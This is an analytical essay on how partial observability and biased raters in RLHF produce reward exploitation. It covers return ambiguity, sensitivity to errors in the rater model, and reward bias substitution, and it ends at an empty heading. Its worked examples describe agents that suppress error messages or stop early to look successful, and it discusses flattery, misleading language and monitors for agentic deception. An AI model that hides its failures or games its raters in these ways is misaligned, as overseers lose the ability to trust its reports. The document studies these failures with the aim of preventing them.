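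These errors arise because the rater's beliefs don't match what the policy does. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing anything. But Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic, and training keeps changing the policy.

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. Installing NumPy is worth 5 if it succeeds and −1 if it fails. By default, the log shows only failures. The agent can turn on verbose logging to show successes too, but this clutters the log and reduces the value of a successful installation to 4. With a 50% chance of success, installing NumPy is worth 2 on average with default logging and 1.5 with verbose logging.

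A silent log could mean that NumPy installed successfully or that the agent never tried to install it. A rater who is 90% sure of success rates a silent log 4.5 higher than installing Python alone, so naive training teaches the agent to stop after installing Python and still get credit for NumPy. If the rater is only 10% sure, training instead pushes the agent towards verbose logging.

### What ratings determine once the beliefs are known

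All these failures come from treating raters as if they saw everything. Suppose instead that developers know B exactly and fit the reward model with it. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited ratings would then leave something open. Another value function G̃ predicts exactly the same ratings as G if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, where G′ lies in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c is harmless because it raises every run equally. The possible changes G′ make up the return ambiguity. A change must meet two conditions to belong to it:

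- **ker B**, the kernel of B, contains the changes that the rater's beliefs average out to zero for every log. The rater would judge every log the same with or without them.
- **im Γ**, the image of Γ, contains the value functions that come from giving each state a reward and adding up the rewards along a run. Γ is the matrix that does the adding.

Some errors leave no ambiguity. In one of their examples, two outcomes are worth −1 and 2, and the rater sees a signal that points to the right outcome two-thirds of the time. The rater values the first signal at ⅔·(−1) + ⅓·2 = 0 and the second at ⅓·(−1) + ⅔·2 = 1. This shrinks the gap from 3 to 1, but because ker B contains only zero, developers who know B can solve the two equations and recover the original gap.

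Now suppose an agent can take one of three actions, and actions a and b look the same to the rater, who thinks them equally likely. The matrix B is:

| What the rater sees | Belief in a | Belief in b | Belief in c |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observation that a and b share | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| The observation that only c produces | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Let a and b be worth 0 each and c be worth 1. Adding 10 to a and subtracting 10 from b changes neither row's expected value, so this change is in ker B. It is also in im Γ, because each action leads to its own state, which can have any reward. A learner with the correct B could therefore value a at 10, choose it, and get 0. A naive learner would give a and b their apparent value of 0, choose c, and get 1. Lang and colleagues use a case like this to show that a learner that accounts for the rater's beliefs can do worse than one that ignores them.

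If some runs always produce identical logs, ker B always contains changes like this one, and only im Γ can rule them out. It does so in the NumPy task, where it is unclear how to divide value between a silent success and stopping after Python. The agent could also do nothing, or try NumPy without Python and fail. Comparing the logs of these two runs shows that a failure lowers a run's value by 1. A run that installs Python and then visibly fails at NumPy must therefore be worth 1 less than installing Python alone, which determines the value of stopping there. The rating of the silent log then gives the value of a silent success, provided the rater gives both explanations some probability. This removes the ambiguity only because developers assume that a failure lowers value by the same amount wherever it occurs.

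Timing can also supply the missing information. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. The rater's beliefs about which state occurred depend on how long it lasted, so comparing short and long episodes can reveal the value of each state.

### Why hiding errors can still pay

The ambiguity remains in the CUDA task. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings determine only the average value of the two kinds of success, weighted by the rater's beliefs. Each is really worth 11, including the value of the drivers. If the rater thinks them equally likely, values of 10 for a success without suppression and 12 for one with it would fit the ratings just as well. With a 50% chance of success, the inferred value of an attempt would then be 3 without suppression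 and 3.5 with it. Suppressing errors has the higher inferred value whenever the two success values each shift by more than half a unit in these directions. The policy then has an incentive to exploit its raters even though the rater model is correct.

This is compatible with the previous section's argument that an agent can't influence its expected conclusion. No rating can change the agent's beliefs about how the two kinds of success differ in value, so its choice depends partly on the prior beliefs its designers gave it. This ambiguity differs from not knowing whether a tendency is a bias or a preference, because here the developers know the rater model completely.

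In a small experiment on the two tasks, Lang and colleagues fitted rewards to a simulated rater's exact choice probabilities and then computed the best policy for those rewards. The naive learner assumed the rater saw everything, while the aware learner used the correct B. In each setting, all ten training runs gave the same policy.

| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Naive learner | Aware learner | Best policy |
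|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors | Installs openly |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Installs openly | Stops after drivers | Stops after drivers |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% success | Stops after Python | Default installation | Default installation |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% success | Verbose installation | Default installation | Default installation |

The aware learner found the best policy in three of the four settings, and the naive learner in none. In the first row, both learners hid errors, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the remaining ambiguity. The second row also has remaining ambiguity, and they attribute the aware learner's success there to luck. All ten runs gave the same result, so this luck probably lies in how the training procedure chooses among rewards that fit equally well. The NumPy rows have no ambiguity, so the theory predicts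 that the aware learner will succeed. The experiment therefore supports the theory, but it provides little evidence about how aware learners would do in ambiguous cases generally.

The three successful policies also look worse to the rater than the naive ones. In the second row, the rater judges the best policy at −4.4 and the naive learner's at −2.5. Developers who judged the correction by whether average ratings rose would reject it in every setting where it worked.

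### Supplying the missing information

Lang and colleagues suggest several ways to deal with the ambiguity, mostly as directions for future research. One is to choose cautiously among the reward functions that fit the ratings. In the three-action example, a learner that must settle on one action and guards against the worst compatible reward would choose c, the only action whose value is certain. That is the right choice there, but the learner would also choose c if a and b were worth 5 each, and so give up 4. Such caution penalises any difference raters cannot detect, including differences that don't matter to them.

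Another option is to let raters see everything in some cases and combine these ratings with ones that take less work. In the CUDA task, developers could show raters the actual commands for both kinds of success and have them compare the two. Enough of these comparisons would reveal the difference in value that raters can't see from the ordinary logs. But developers would need to know which details to reveal, and there may be many in a long task.

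Raters could also question the system about what it did. This might avoid having to model the rater's beliefs, but developers would have to find out what the system itself believes and translate it into terms people understand. Lang and colleagues compare this to eliciting latent knowledge, the unsolved problem of getting a model to report what it knows about a situation that its overseers can't see.

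Developers would need to know B even where the ambiguity vanishes. In that case, Lang and colleagues prove that sufficiently small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred values. But even an approximate B is hard to write down, because beliefs differ between people and nobody has a probability for every possible sequence of events inside a computer. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest modelling what raters believe about the features that matter to them.

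### Beliefs about features

Leon Lang and Patrick Forré develop this suggestion in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. In one example, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand, and some thought the hand was grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. Developers who know about this mistake can interpret the good ratings as approval of grasping.

In their theory, each run has a list of feature strengths, such as how fully the hand grasped the ball. The run's value is the sum of these strengths, each weighted by how much the rater likes that feature. The rater sees an observation and forms a belief about each strength. These beliefs may be wrong even if the rater sees everything. For example, a rater can read every line of a mathematical proof and still be unable to tell whether it is correct. The theory therefore covers raters who lack the skill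 to judge an output as well as those who lack information.

Lang and Forré call a belief model *complete* when ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of any run. They prove that a model is complete if each run's true list of feature strengths is a weighted sum (negative weights are allowed) of the lists that raters believe are correct for some observations. Raters don't have to judge every run correctly, or even see every run. Developers could show them simulations or easier cases, as long as the raters' beliefs about those cases cover the right combinations of features.

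The CUDA task shows how this can help. Suppose the rater cares about four features: installed drivers, a successful CUDA installation, a failed one, and suppressed error messages. Lang and Forré's main theory assumes that raters can give each observation a numerical score, so developers can infer the value of the drivers and the penalty for a failure from the scores for visible failures. Because developers also know how strongly the rater suspects a hidden failure, they can then use the score for a log that shows only drivers to infer how much the rater dislikes suppressed errors. Finally, the score for a successful installation gives them the value of CUDA. This determines all four values, which rank an open installation above a hidden one.

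However, the features resolve the ambiguity only as well as they describe what the rater cares about. Here they treat suppressing errors as equally bad whether the installation fails or succeeds, but the user in the original example minds it only when it hides a failure. If the rater thinks open and hidden successes are equally likely, the feature model assigns them values of 11.5 and 10.5, although both are worth 11. This mistake is harmless because it favours openness, but no rating could have revealed it.

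Lang and Forré assume that developers know the features, their true strengths in each run and what raters believe about them. Nobody has a list of the features humans use, so they relax this requirement. A belief model *covers* the true one if it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true one allows. If the covering model is also complete, developers can use it instead and still infer the right values. A richer model is more likely to include whatever raters care about, and so to cover the true one, but it may be harder to make complete because each added feature is one more thing that raters' beliefs must help determine.

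They suggest building covering models from adapted foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. A linear translation from the model's internal features to the rater's would be enough if it matched the rater's beliefs about each observation. They note that this resembles sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find human-interpretable features inside language models. The proposal is preliminary, and the paper is theoretical.

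### Evidence from language models

Experiments with language models have reproduced the naive failure. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to over 80%, a reported 48% increase. On a benchmark called Marketplace, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language measured, including unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). These results fit the theory's account of outputs that look better than they are, but the experiment did not test whether modelling raters' beliefs would help.

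Other researchers have measured beliefs directly. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) introduces belief misalignment, a metric that compares what a listener believes about each feature of a situation with the truth. These beliefs resemble the feature beliefs in Lang and Forré's theory. But the metric measures how badly the speaker has misled the listener, not what the listener values. It also requires researchers to know the truth about every feature, and raters of a complex task often lack that knowledge.

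Raters can also misjudge a response because its consequences come later. *RLHS* (2025) argues that this differs from the problem Lang and colleagues study, since their analysis leaves out how a response affects the user's later decisions and well-being. Someone may see everything a shopping assistant wrote and still not know whether they will regret the purchase. The paper proposes hindsight simulation, which bases feedback on what happens after the interaction. Like showing raters the full commands in the CUDA task, this adds information to the ratings instead of trying to reconstruct it afterwards.

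*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rejects belief modelling for open-ended tasks because researchers would have to specify the possible beliefs by hand. It instead trains a second model to monitor the agent. The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did and reports deception, a separate verifier checks these reports, and the agent loses reward for each confirmed report. The paper proves that if the verifier is perfect and the penalties exceed what the agent gains from deception, every equilibrium between agent and monitor is free of deception. The result also holds if the verifier makes some errors, provided that correct reports still score higher than incorrect ones and the penalties remain large enough.

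In tests on small language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in a role-playing task by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative. It also improved the rate of success without deception by 15.3% on a search task and 39.8% on a shopping task, and the gains persisted when a weaker model monitored a stronger one. This is fairly good evidence for giving the evaluation access to the full record. However, the experiments did not include a learner that inverts raters' beliefs, and no published experiment seems to have tested one with a language model. The method also depends on the full record containing evidence of the deception and on the verifier recognising it.

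## How much incentive an approximately right rater model leaves

The case for bias correction has so far assumed an exact rater model, but no real model will be exact. Some theoretical results suggest that small errors do little harm, and others suggest that they can ruin the inferred reward. Most of these results concern inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), in which a program infers what people value from their behavior rather than from ratings. Bias correction faces the same difficulty because it also inverts a model of human choice.

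### Reasons to expect small errors to stay small

Hong and colleagues relate the error in a model of a person to the error in the reward inferred with it. They measure the model's error as the KL divergence between the person's actual choices and the predicted ones, averaged over the situations the person meets. They measure the reward's error as the squared distance between the true parameters θ* and the inferred parameters θ̃. Under certain conditions, they prove that

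E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · (average KL divergence)

where c is larger when each choice gives sharper evidence about θ.

The main condition is strong log-concavity. Roughly, if an action becomes less likely as a reward parameter rises, it must not become more likely again as the parameter rises further. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate got better. Hong and colleagues think many natural biases meet this condition, but they also give a simple navigation problem that violates it. They also assume that exactly one reward fits the data best, which sets return ambiguity aside.

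The flattery example meets these conditions if we treat the difference in quality between two answers as the unknown. The flattering answer is 0.5 worse but has two more units of flattery, and the rater picks it 62% of the time. A rater model with b̂ = 0.4 instead of 0.5 predicts 57% for the same pair, so the KL divergence is about 0.005. If the rater never judges two answers to be more than 2 units apart, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the error in the inferred difference to 0.30. The developers infer that the flattering answer is 0.3 worse instead of 0.5, so the actual error is 0.2.

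The guarantee can also be too loose to use. For short-sighted people, Hong and colleagues bound the KL divergence by a multiple of the error in the discount factor γ. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its value. With five possible actions, rewards of at most 1, a true γ of 0.9 and an assumed γ of 0.95, their formula gives a bound of 100, which rules out almost nothing.

The experiments are therefore more informative than the constants. On small grids, a simulated person who was either short-sighted or overconfident about controlling their movements chose between a distant goal and a nearby waypoint. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning to play. In each case, the error in the inferred reward rose less than proportionally with the KL divergence.

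Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers moved their assumed model from near-optimal play towards the imitation policy, the inferred reward steadily improved. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because only the landing pad's position was unknown and the model moved in a straight line towards the right answer. In practice, research on raters might correct one part of a model and leave another wrong.

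Lang and colleagues prove a similar result for raters who see only part of what a system did. Suppose the ratings leave no return ambiguity, and developers use a belief matrix that differs from the true B by at most ρ. If ρ is small enough, the inferred values G̃ satisfy

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · Q

where Q depends on how well B preserves differences in value. The result also limits how much true value a policy loses when it is optimal for G̃ instead of G, which Hong and colleagues' theorem does not do.

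The previous section's example of two outcomes, worth −1 and 2, shows that Q can be very large. A signal that is right two-thirds of the time shrinks the gap between the outcomes from 3 to 1. Developers who think the signal is right 70% of the time will infer a gap of 2.5, which is a tolerable mistake. If the signal is right only 51% of the time, however, the rater sees a gap of 0.06. Developers who assume 52% will then infer a gap of 1.5, and developers who assume 49% will infer −3, which reverses the preference. An error of two percentage points in the rater model is harmless in the first case but disastrous in the second, because much less of the rater's preference survives in the ratings.

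### Reasons to expect small errors to grow

Hong and colleagues also prove that a nearly correct model of a person's behavior can get their reward badly wrong. When actions can vary continuously, for any assumed model and any dataset there is a possible person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, but whose inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. Unlucky data doesn't explain the error, because every recorded action is the one this person was most likely to take.

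In their illustration, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether they like high or low numbers. The program sees one pick. The possible person behaves as the model predicts, except that if their θ is below 0.001, they strongly favour a tiny window around the number the program saw. If the window is narrow enough, the KL divergence stays negligible. The pick is then overwhelming evidence that θ is low, but a program whose model omits the window may infer from a high pick that θ is high.

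Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice because the person's quirk has to fit the dataset exactly. That seems right for data from people going about a task. Their argument is less reassuring once a policy searches for high-scoring outputs, because the search can find quirks that ordinary data would rarely reveal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion without tailoring the person to a dataset. They measure the distance between two reward functions with a STARC metric, which compares how the functions rank policies and ignores differences that never affect the ranking, such as overall scale. The distance is 0 when the functions rank all policies the same way, 1 when they rank them in opposite ways, and about 0.5 when the functions are unrelated.

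They prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, then two reward functions can have almost opposite rankings and still produce almost the same behaviour. In the simplest case, one person very slightly prefers tea and another very slightly prefers coffee, so each chooses tea about half the time. A tiny error in the model of their choices is then enough to make one look like the other.

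Skalse and Abate also show that a slightly wrong discount factor can leave an inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one. A reward function can include terms that subtract Φ(s) when a person leaves state s and add γ·Φ(s′) when they enter the next state s′. For someone with discount factor γ, these terms cancel over time and do not affect behaviour. A program that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore cannot determine from behaviour whether the reward includes them. If the correct discount factor is 0.98, they no longer cancel, and 0.01·Φ(s′) remains at each step. With Φ = 1000, that is 10 per step, enough to outweigh ordinary rewards. The same problem arises when the program's model of how actions change the world is slightly wrong.

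This argument needs reward functions with enormous values that happen to cancel out. A program that favours simple reward functions might never infer one, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the set of possible reward functions could avoid some of their negative results, provided the set still contains the true one. Their theorems about discounting and dynamics also don't apply directly to a rater who compares two finished answers, because that comparison involves no sequence of states. They are more relevant to raters who judge an agent partway through a long task.

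Some errors in the rater model are harmless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that a program using the Boltzmann model still ranks all policies correctly if it has the wrong β. It also finds the best policies when people err in ways the Boltzmann model doesn't describe, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best actions most often. This second guarantee doesn't hold for flattery, because the rater in the example picks the worse answer 62% of the time.

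A wrong β may also start to matter once developers subtract a bias. Suppose the true β is 1 but developers assume 0.5. The fitted reward is then 2q + f instead of q + 0.5f, which gives the same ranking on a doubled scale. If the developers subtract 0.5f, a bias estimate from a separate study with the right scale, the result is 2q + 0.5f, and flattery keeps half its original worth relative to quality. To remove the bias fully, they would need to estimate b on the same scale as the fitted reward.

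### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Suppose two answers differ by 0.05 in quality, and the worse one has one more unit of flattery. With b = 0.5 and b̂ = 0.4, the inferred reward puts the worse answer ahead by 0.05. How serious this mistake looks depends on the measure. The error in the inferred difference is 0.1, which is small by the kind of measure Hong and colleagues use. For a choice between these two answers, the STARC distance is 1, the worst possible, because the ranking is backwards. Yet a policy that always picks the worse answer loses only 0.05 in true value.

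Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for using plain distance, because a reward function and its opposite can be arbitrarily close if both are small. They also object that real data rarely single out one reward function, and that nobody has established when strong log-concavity holds. These criticisms are fair, but a measure that ignores scale counts a reversed preference as a total failure even when the person hardly cares about the outcome. The amount of true value at stake also matters to anyone deciding whether to deploy a correction.

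The two sides also ask for different guarantees. Hong and colleagues' positive theorem gives an average guarantee, taken over the data and the situations that people actually meet. Skalse and Abate ask whether inference works for every reward function in a given set, so a single counterexample makes it fail. They describe their analysis as essentially worst-case, and suggest that a program could still do well with high probability if the true reward is likely to be simple and the program searches for simple rewards.

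Hong and colleagues did not try to bound the performance of a policy trained on the inferred reward. They explain that some environments amplify small differences between the true and inferred rewards, so no such bound is possible without knowing where the policy will act. This is a serious gap for RLHF, because developers fit a reward model in order to optimise against it.

### What optimisation does to a residual error

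The effect of optimisation is easy to calculate in the flattery example. The figures that follow are illustrative arithmetic, not measurements. Suppose that under the starting policy, flattery follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, independently of quality. Training against the remaining slope of b − b̂ multiplies the probability of each output by exp((b − b̂)f/τ), which shifts the normal distribution without changing its width. The new mean is

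average flattery after training = (b − b̂)/τ

With b = 0.5, this gives:

| Estimate b̂ | Remaining slope | Average flattery at τ = 0.1 | Average flattery at τ = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.5 (exact) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −0.2 | −2 | −10 |

At τ = 0.1, a correction that captures 80% of the bias removes 80% of the flattery. But if developers then strengthen optimisation by cutting τ to 0.02, average flattery returns to 5, its level at τ = 0.1 with no correction. Overestimating the bias makes the system less flattering than it was before training, and stronger optimisation magnifies this error too.

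To keep average flattery within 1 of its starting value, the error in b̂ must therefore be no more than τ. Developers could estimate b by having raters compare answers that are equally good but differ by one unit of flattery. A standard error of 0.1 would take about 430 comparisons, and a standard error of 0.02 would take about 10,600, so five times stronger optimisation requires about 25 times as much data. More data only removes sampling error, so if the rater model has the wrong form, the estimate will still converge on the wrong number.

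If quality also starts with a variance of 1, training raises its average by 1/τ, so quality and flattery grow together. For a given KL divergence from the starting policy, training loses about 11% of the possible gain in quality when the remaining slope is 0.5, but only 0.5% when it is 0.1. By this measure, the 80% correction solves almost the whole problem. However, this calculation assumes normal distributions, which have no upper limit, but the quality of real answers is limited. Once an answer is correct and clear, there may be little quality left to gain, but training can still add flattery.

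Rare errors are more dangerous. Suppose a corrected reward is exactly right except for one strange kind of answer, which the starting policy produces one time in a million. These answers score 2 more than the others but are really worth 1 less. The average error under the starting policy is three millionths. With τ = 1, training makes the strange answers about seven times as common, and nobody would notice. With τ = 0.1, training multiplies their odds by about 485 million, so they make up 99.8% of what the system produces and the trained policy loses nearly a full unit of value.

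Partial corrections behave differently if each unit of flattery lowers quality by a fixed amount. Suppose each unit takes up space that would otherwise add 0.2 to quality, an answer can hold at most five units, and the policy picks the highest-scoring answer. It will use all five units whenever b − b̂ is more than 0.2. With b = 0.5, raising b̂ from 0 to 0.25 halves the remaining slope but doesn't change the answers. Once b̂ passes 0.3, all the flattery disappears, even though b̂ is still well below b.

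The results differ because the penalties grow differently. In the normal example, the KL penalty rises with the square of the distance from the starting policy, so a small amount of flattery is always worth adding. With a fixed penalty per unit, flattery is worth adding only if it gains more reward per unit than the penalty takes away. Real systems probably have both kinds of penalty, so developers can't assume that halving the error in b̂ will halve the exploitation.

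### Errors in what the model leaves out

The calculations so far assume that the rater model has the right form but one slightly wrong parameter value. A rater model may also leave out something that affects ratings, and the omission may go unnoticed because no parameter value looks wrong.

One candidate is what raters believe about the system's abilities. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If the trained car is less reliable, training on this preference could send it over the edge. The rater wants a quick and safe arrival in either case, but the best road depends on how well the car drives.

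They propose a rater model in which people judge each action by how well it would turn out if the system then behaved as they expect. They also prove that if a wrong expectation makes a rater misjudge the value of one action by δ, the trained policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a misjudgement of 0.1 could cause a loss of up to 10. The theorem assumes raters who make no random errors and a policy that learns each situation separately. A misjudgement does no harm if it is too small to change which action the rater prefers, so there is a threshold, as with the fixed cost of flattery.

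A simulation on a 7-by-7 grid with cliffs varied how often the agent moved at random and how often simulated raters thought it did. An agent that never moved at random got an average return of 7.92 with accurate raters. Its return was 3.49 when raters thought it moved at random 10% of the time, 1.71 when they thought 30%, and 3.47 when they thought 50%, so larger errors were not always worse. Accurate beliefs weren't always best either. An agent that did move at random 10% of the time got 1.47 with accurate raters and 3.11 with raters who thought it never did. So accuracy usually helped, but without the steady relationship that Hong and colleagues found.

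Dandekar and colleagues then tested whether such beliefs affect real people. Some participants watched a video of a simulated car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. All three groups then compared pairs of clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Each group had 46 people after attention checks. Those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis used only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence.

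This is modest evidence that a single video can change ratings without any obvious change in what people want from a car. Developers whose rater model has no term for beliefs would mistake the difference in ratings for a difference in values, and infer that one group cares more about safety, even if they corrected perfectly for flattery.

The rater model may also omit raters' own condition. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that stressed or distressed raters may come to prefer replies that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Suppose 20% of ratings come from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of picking a validating reply by 15 percentage points. Ratings that would otherwise split evenly then split 53 to 47 in favor of the validating reply, which adds 0.12 to its reward. Training multiplies that reply's relative odds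 by about 3.3 at τ = 0.1 and by about 400 at τ = 0.02.

The shares and shifts in this example are illustrative, and the paper measures no such effect. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and it acknowledges that direct evidence from preference ranking is limited. Its proposed pilot study would check whether validation in model outputs can be measured reliably, but would not test whether strained raters caused it. To test that, researchers would need controlled experiments or companies' records of individual raters. Checking a reward model against new ratings from the same people wouldn't help, because those ratings would contain the same bias.

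Omitted conditions can also make a correction wrong for almost every prompt even when it is right on average. Suppose b = 0.9 for strained raters and 0.4 for others, and strain affects the 20% of prompts that deal with distressing subjects. Developers who set b̂ to the average bias, 0.5, leave a slope of 0.4 on distressing prompts and −0.1 on the rest. At τ = 0.1, average flattery becomes 4 on distressing prompts and −1 on the rest, which averages to zero. The overall figure therefore shows no change, even though the system flatters the users who are probably most vulnerable to it.

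### When the policy changes the conditions

Developers estimate a correction from one set of outputs and raters, but training then produces different outputs. Hong and colleagues' guarantee averages over the situations in the original data, so an error in a situation that the data rarely cover has little effect on it, even though the trained policy may reach that situation often. In the flattery example, developers might estimate b from answers with between −2 and 2 units of flattery, then train a policy whose answers average 5. If raters start to find compliments irritating at 4 units, a straight-line correction will be wrong for most of what the policy now produces.

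If developers then collect new ratings of the trained policy's outputs, those outputs also affect the raters' state. Long answers tire raters, for example, and tired raters may rely more on tone. Suppose b is 0.5 for short answers and rises by 0.1 for each extra page. A correction of 0.5 is exact for short answers, but with three extra pages b is 0.8, so three units of flattery earn 0.9 in undeserved reward. Neither extra length alone nor flattery in a short answer earns anything, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem.

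The system's behaviour can also change what raters believe about it. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of what the current system does, which they count as calibration rather than manipulation only if the examples are representative. If a policy hides its failures, the examples will be unrepresentative even if the people running the study mislead no one. Raters who never see it fail may come to trust it with riskier actions, and would then reward it for taking them.

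Re-estimating b after every round, as suggested earlier, helps less than it seems to, because each new estimate describes how raters responded to the previous policy. If each round of training raises b by another 0.1, the correction is always 0.1 too small, which at τ = 0.1 keeps average flattery one unit above where it started. Training less in each round should reduce both how much the raters change and how much the policy gains from the outdated estimate, but it would also slow the system's improvement.

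## How correcting one bias can move exploitation to another

The calculations so far have mostly followed one bias at a time, but raters have many. A rater model that describes flattery perfectly may omit length, confidence or formatting. Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting a single bias tends to redirect optimisation towards the others, because the features that reward models overvalue tend to occur together in real text and each is a partial sign of quality. They call this reward bias substitution. It matters most when developers notice a bias after training, correct it and train again, as they usually do. Each round could shift optimisation to another bias, which the next round would then have to correct.

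### Three outcomes that look alike

Suppose developers correct a reward model's preference for long answers, and the system they train with it sounds too sure of itself. The reward model may have overvalued confidence from the start, so that the system would have sounded just as sure without the correction. The correction then left one bias exploitable but made nothing worse. Alternatively, the system may sound surer than it would have without the correction, and only in this case has exploitation moved. A third possibility is that the correction was too large and introduced an error that neither the raters nor the original reward model made. The reward model now penalizes length, so the system drops the caveats that made its answers longer.

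Lamparth and colleagues sort corrections by their effect on training. They compare two policies trained from the same starting policy with the same τ, one on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They ask whether the correction raised true reward, and whether it changed the average amount of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if increasing it, with the prompt and the other features held fixed, doesn't change the expected true reward.

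| Effect on true reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | Silent non-op (the correction achieves nothing) | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a contaminated success, the gain from correcting the first bias outweighs any harm from the second. Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too large, in which case a smaller one would help. It can also happen because the feature reflected something raters value, in which case a smaller correction may only do less damage. A further label, audit-distribution sensitivity, covers recipes whose results depend on the outputs used to estimate them. For example, a length correction might succeed when estimated from human preferences but fail when estimated from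 an AI judge's preferences.

These labels don't exactly match the three outcomes above. A correction that improves answers but leaves the system just as overconfident counts as a successful mitigation, although the system still exploits its raters. Any change in another spurious feature, even a decrease, counts as redirection, so a length correction that also made answers less overconfident could count as substitution. It seems clearer to keep "substitution" for cases where the exploitation of another bias increases. The definition also excludes movement onto features that are partly informative, as length often is, so Lamparth and colleagues accept that it will miss some substitution.

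### When removing a reward for length raises confidence

A small calculation shows when exploitation moves. It uses the kind of linear model with which Lamparth and colleagues illustrate their taxonomy, but the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose every answer has a length and a confidence, and under the starting policy both follow normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is −0.5, because longer answers tend to contain more hedges. Raters value neither feature for its own sake, but the reward model adds 0.5 per unit of length and 0.3 per unit of confidence. With τ = 1, training shifts each average by the feature's own slope plus the correlation times the other slope:

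average length = 0.5 + (−0.5)(0.3) = 0.35

average confidence = 0.3 + (−0.5)(0.5) = 0.05

The reward for confidence has almost no visible effect, because the reward for length favours answers with hedges. Now suppose developers remove the length slope exactly:

average length = 0 + (−0.5)(0.3) = −0.15

average confidence = 0.3 + (−0.5)(0) = 0.30

The system now sounds noticeably more confident than it would have without the correction. Its answers are also shorter than before training, although the reward doesn't favour brevity, because confident answers tend to be short. The result depends heavily on the correlation:

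| Correlation | Length before correction | Confidence before | Length after correction | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.05 | −0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| +0.5 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

When length and confidence are uncorrelated, confidence rises by 0.30 whether or not developers correct for length, so the correction doesn't shift exploitation to confidence. When they are positively correlated, correcting for length also nearly halves the exploitation of confidence. Correcting one bias can therefore shift exploitation to another, but doesn't always, and developers can get some warning by measuring how features correlate in the starting policy's outputs.

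A smaller correction makes the substitution milder. If developers subtract 0.35 per unit of length instead of 0.5, average length does not change and average confidence rises to 0.225. They might do this by accident, because 0.35 is the slope they would find if they compared reward with length and ignored confidence. Removing both slopes returns both averages to zero.

In the first row, the correction raises confidence by 0.25, which is the length slope multiplied by the correlation, with the sign reversed. This figure doesn't depend on the reward for confidence, which stays at 0.3 per unit, so the incentive to sound confident has not grown. Confidence rises because the correction removes a reward for length that had been holding it down, so "redirected pressure" is a slightly misleading name for the effect.

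Pressure can move more literally when developers fix the amount of optimisation instead of τ, as in best-of-N sampling. Suppose the reward also includes quality, with a slope of 1 and a variance of 1, and that quality, length and confidence are independent. Choosing the best of 16 answers by the original reward raises average quality by 1.53 and average confidence by 0.46. Without the length slope, the increases are 1.69 and 0.51, because the selection that used to favour length now favours the remaining features. Most of it goes to quality here, so the correction is clearly worth making. The trade-off between quality and confidence would be worse for a system whose answers had little room to improve in quality.

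Even an exact correction can look like an overcorrection. In an example that leaves out confidence, length is worthless in itself but has a correlation of 0.3 with quality. At τ = 1, training on the original reward raises average quality by 1.15, while training on the corrected reward raises it by only 1.00, because rewarding length also favoured better answers. Under Lamparth and colleagues' taxonomy, this would count as overcorrection. But the policy trained on the corrected reward has moved less far from the starting policy. If developers lower τ to about 0.80, so that it moves as far as the other policy did, average quality rises by 1.24. Lamparth and colleagues recognise the related problem that a correction changes the overall scale of the reward, and therefore how strongly a given τ optimises it. They suggest rescaling the corrected reward before comparing policies.

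### The length-penalty experiment

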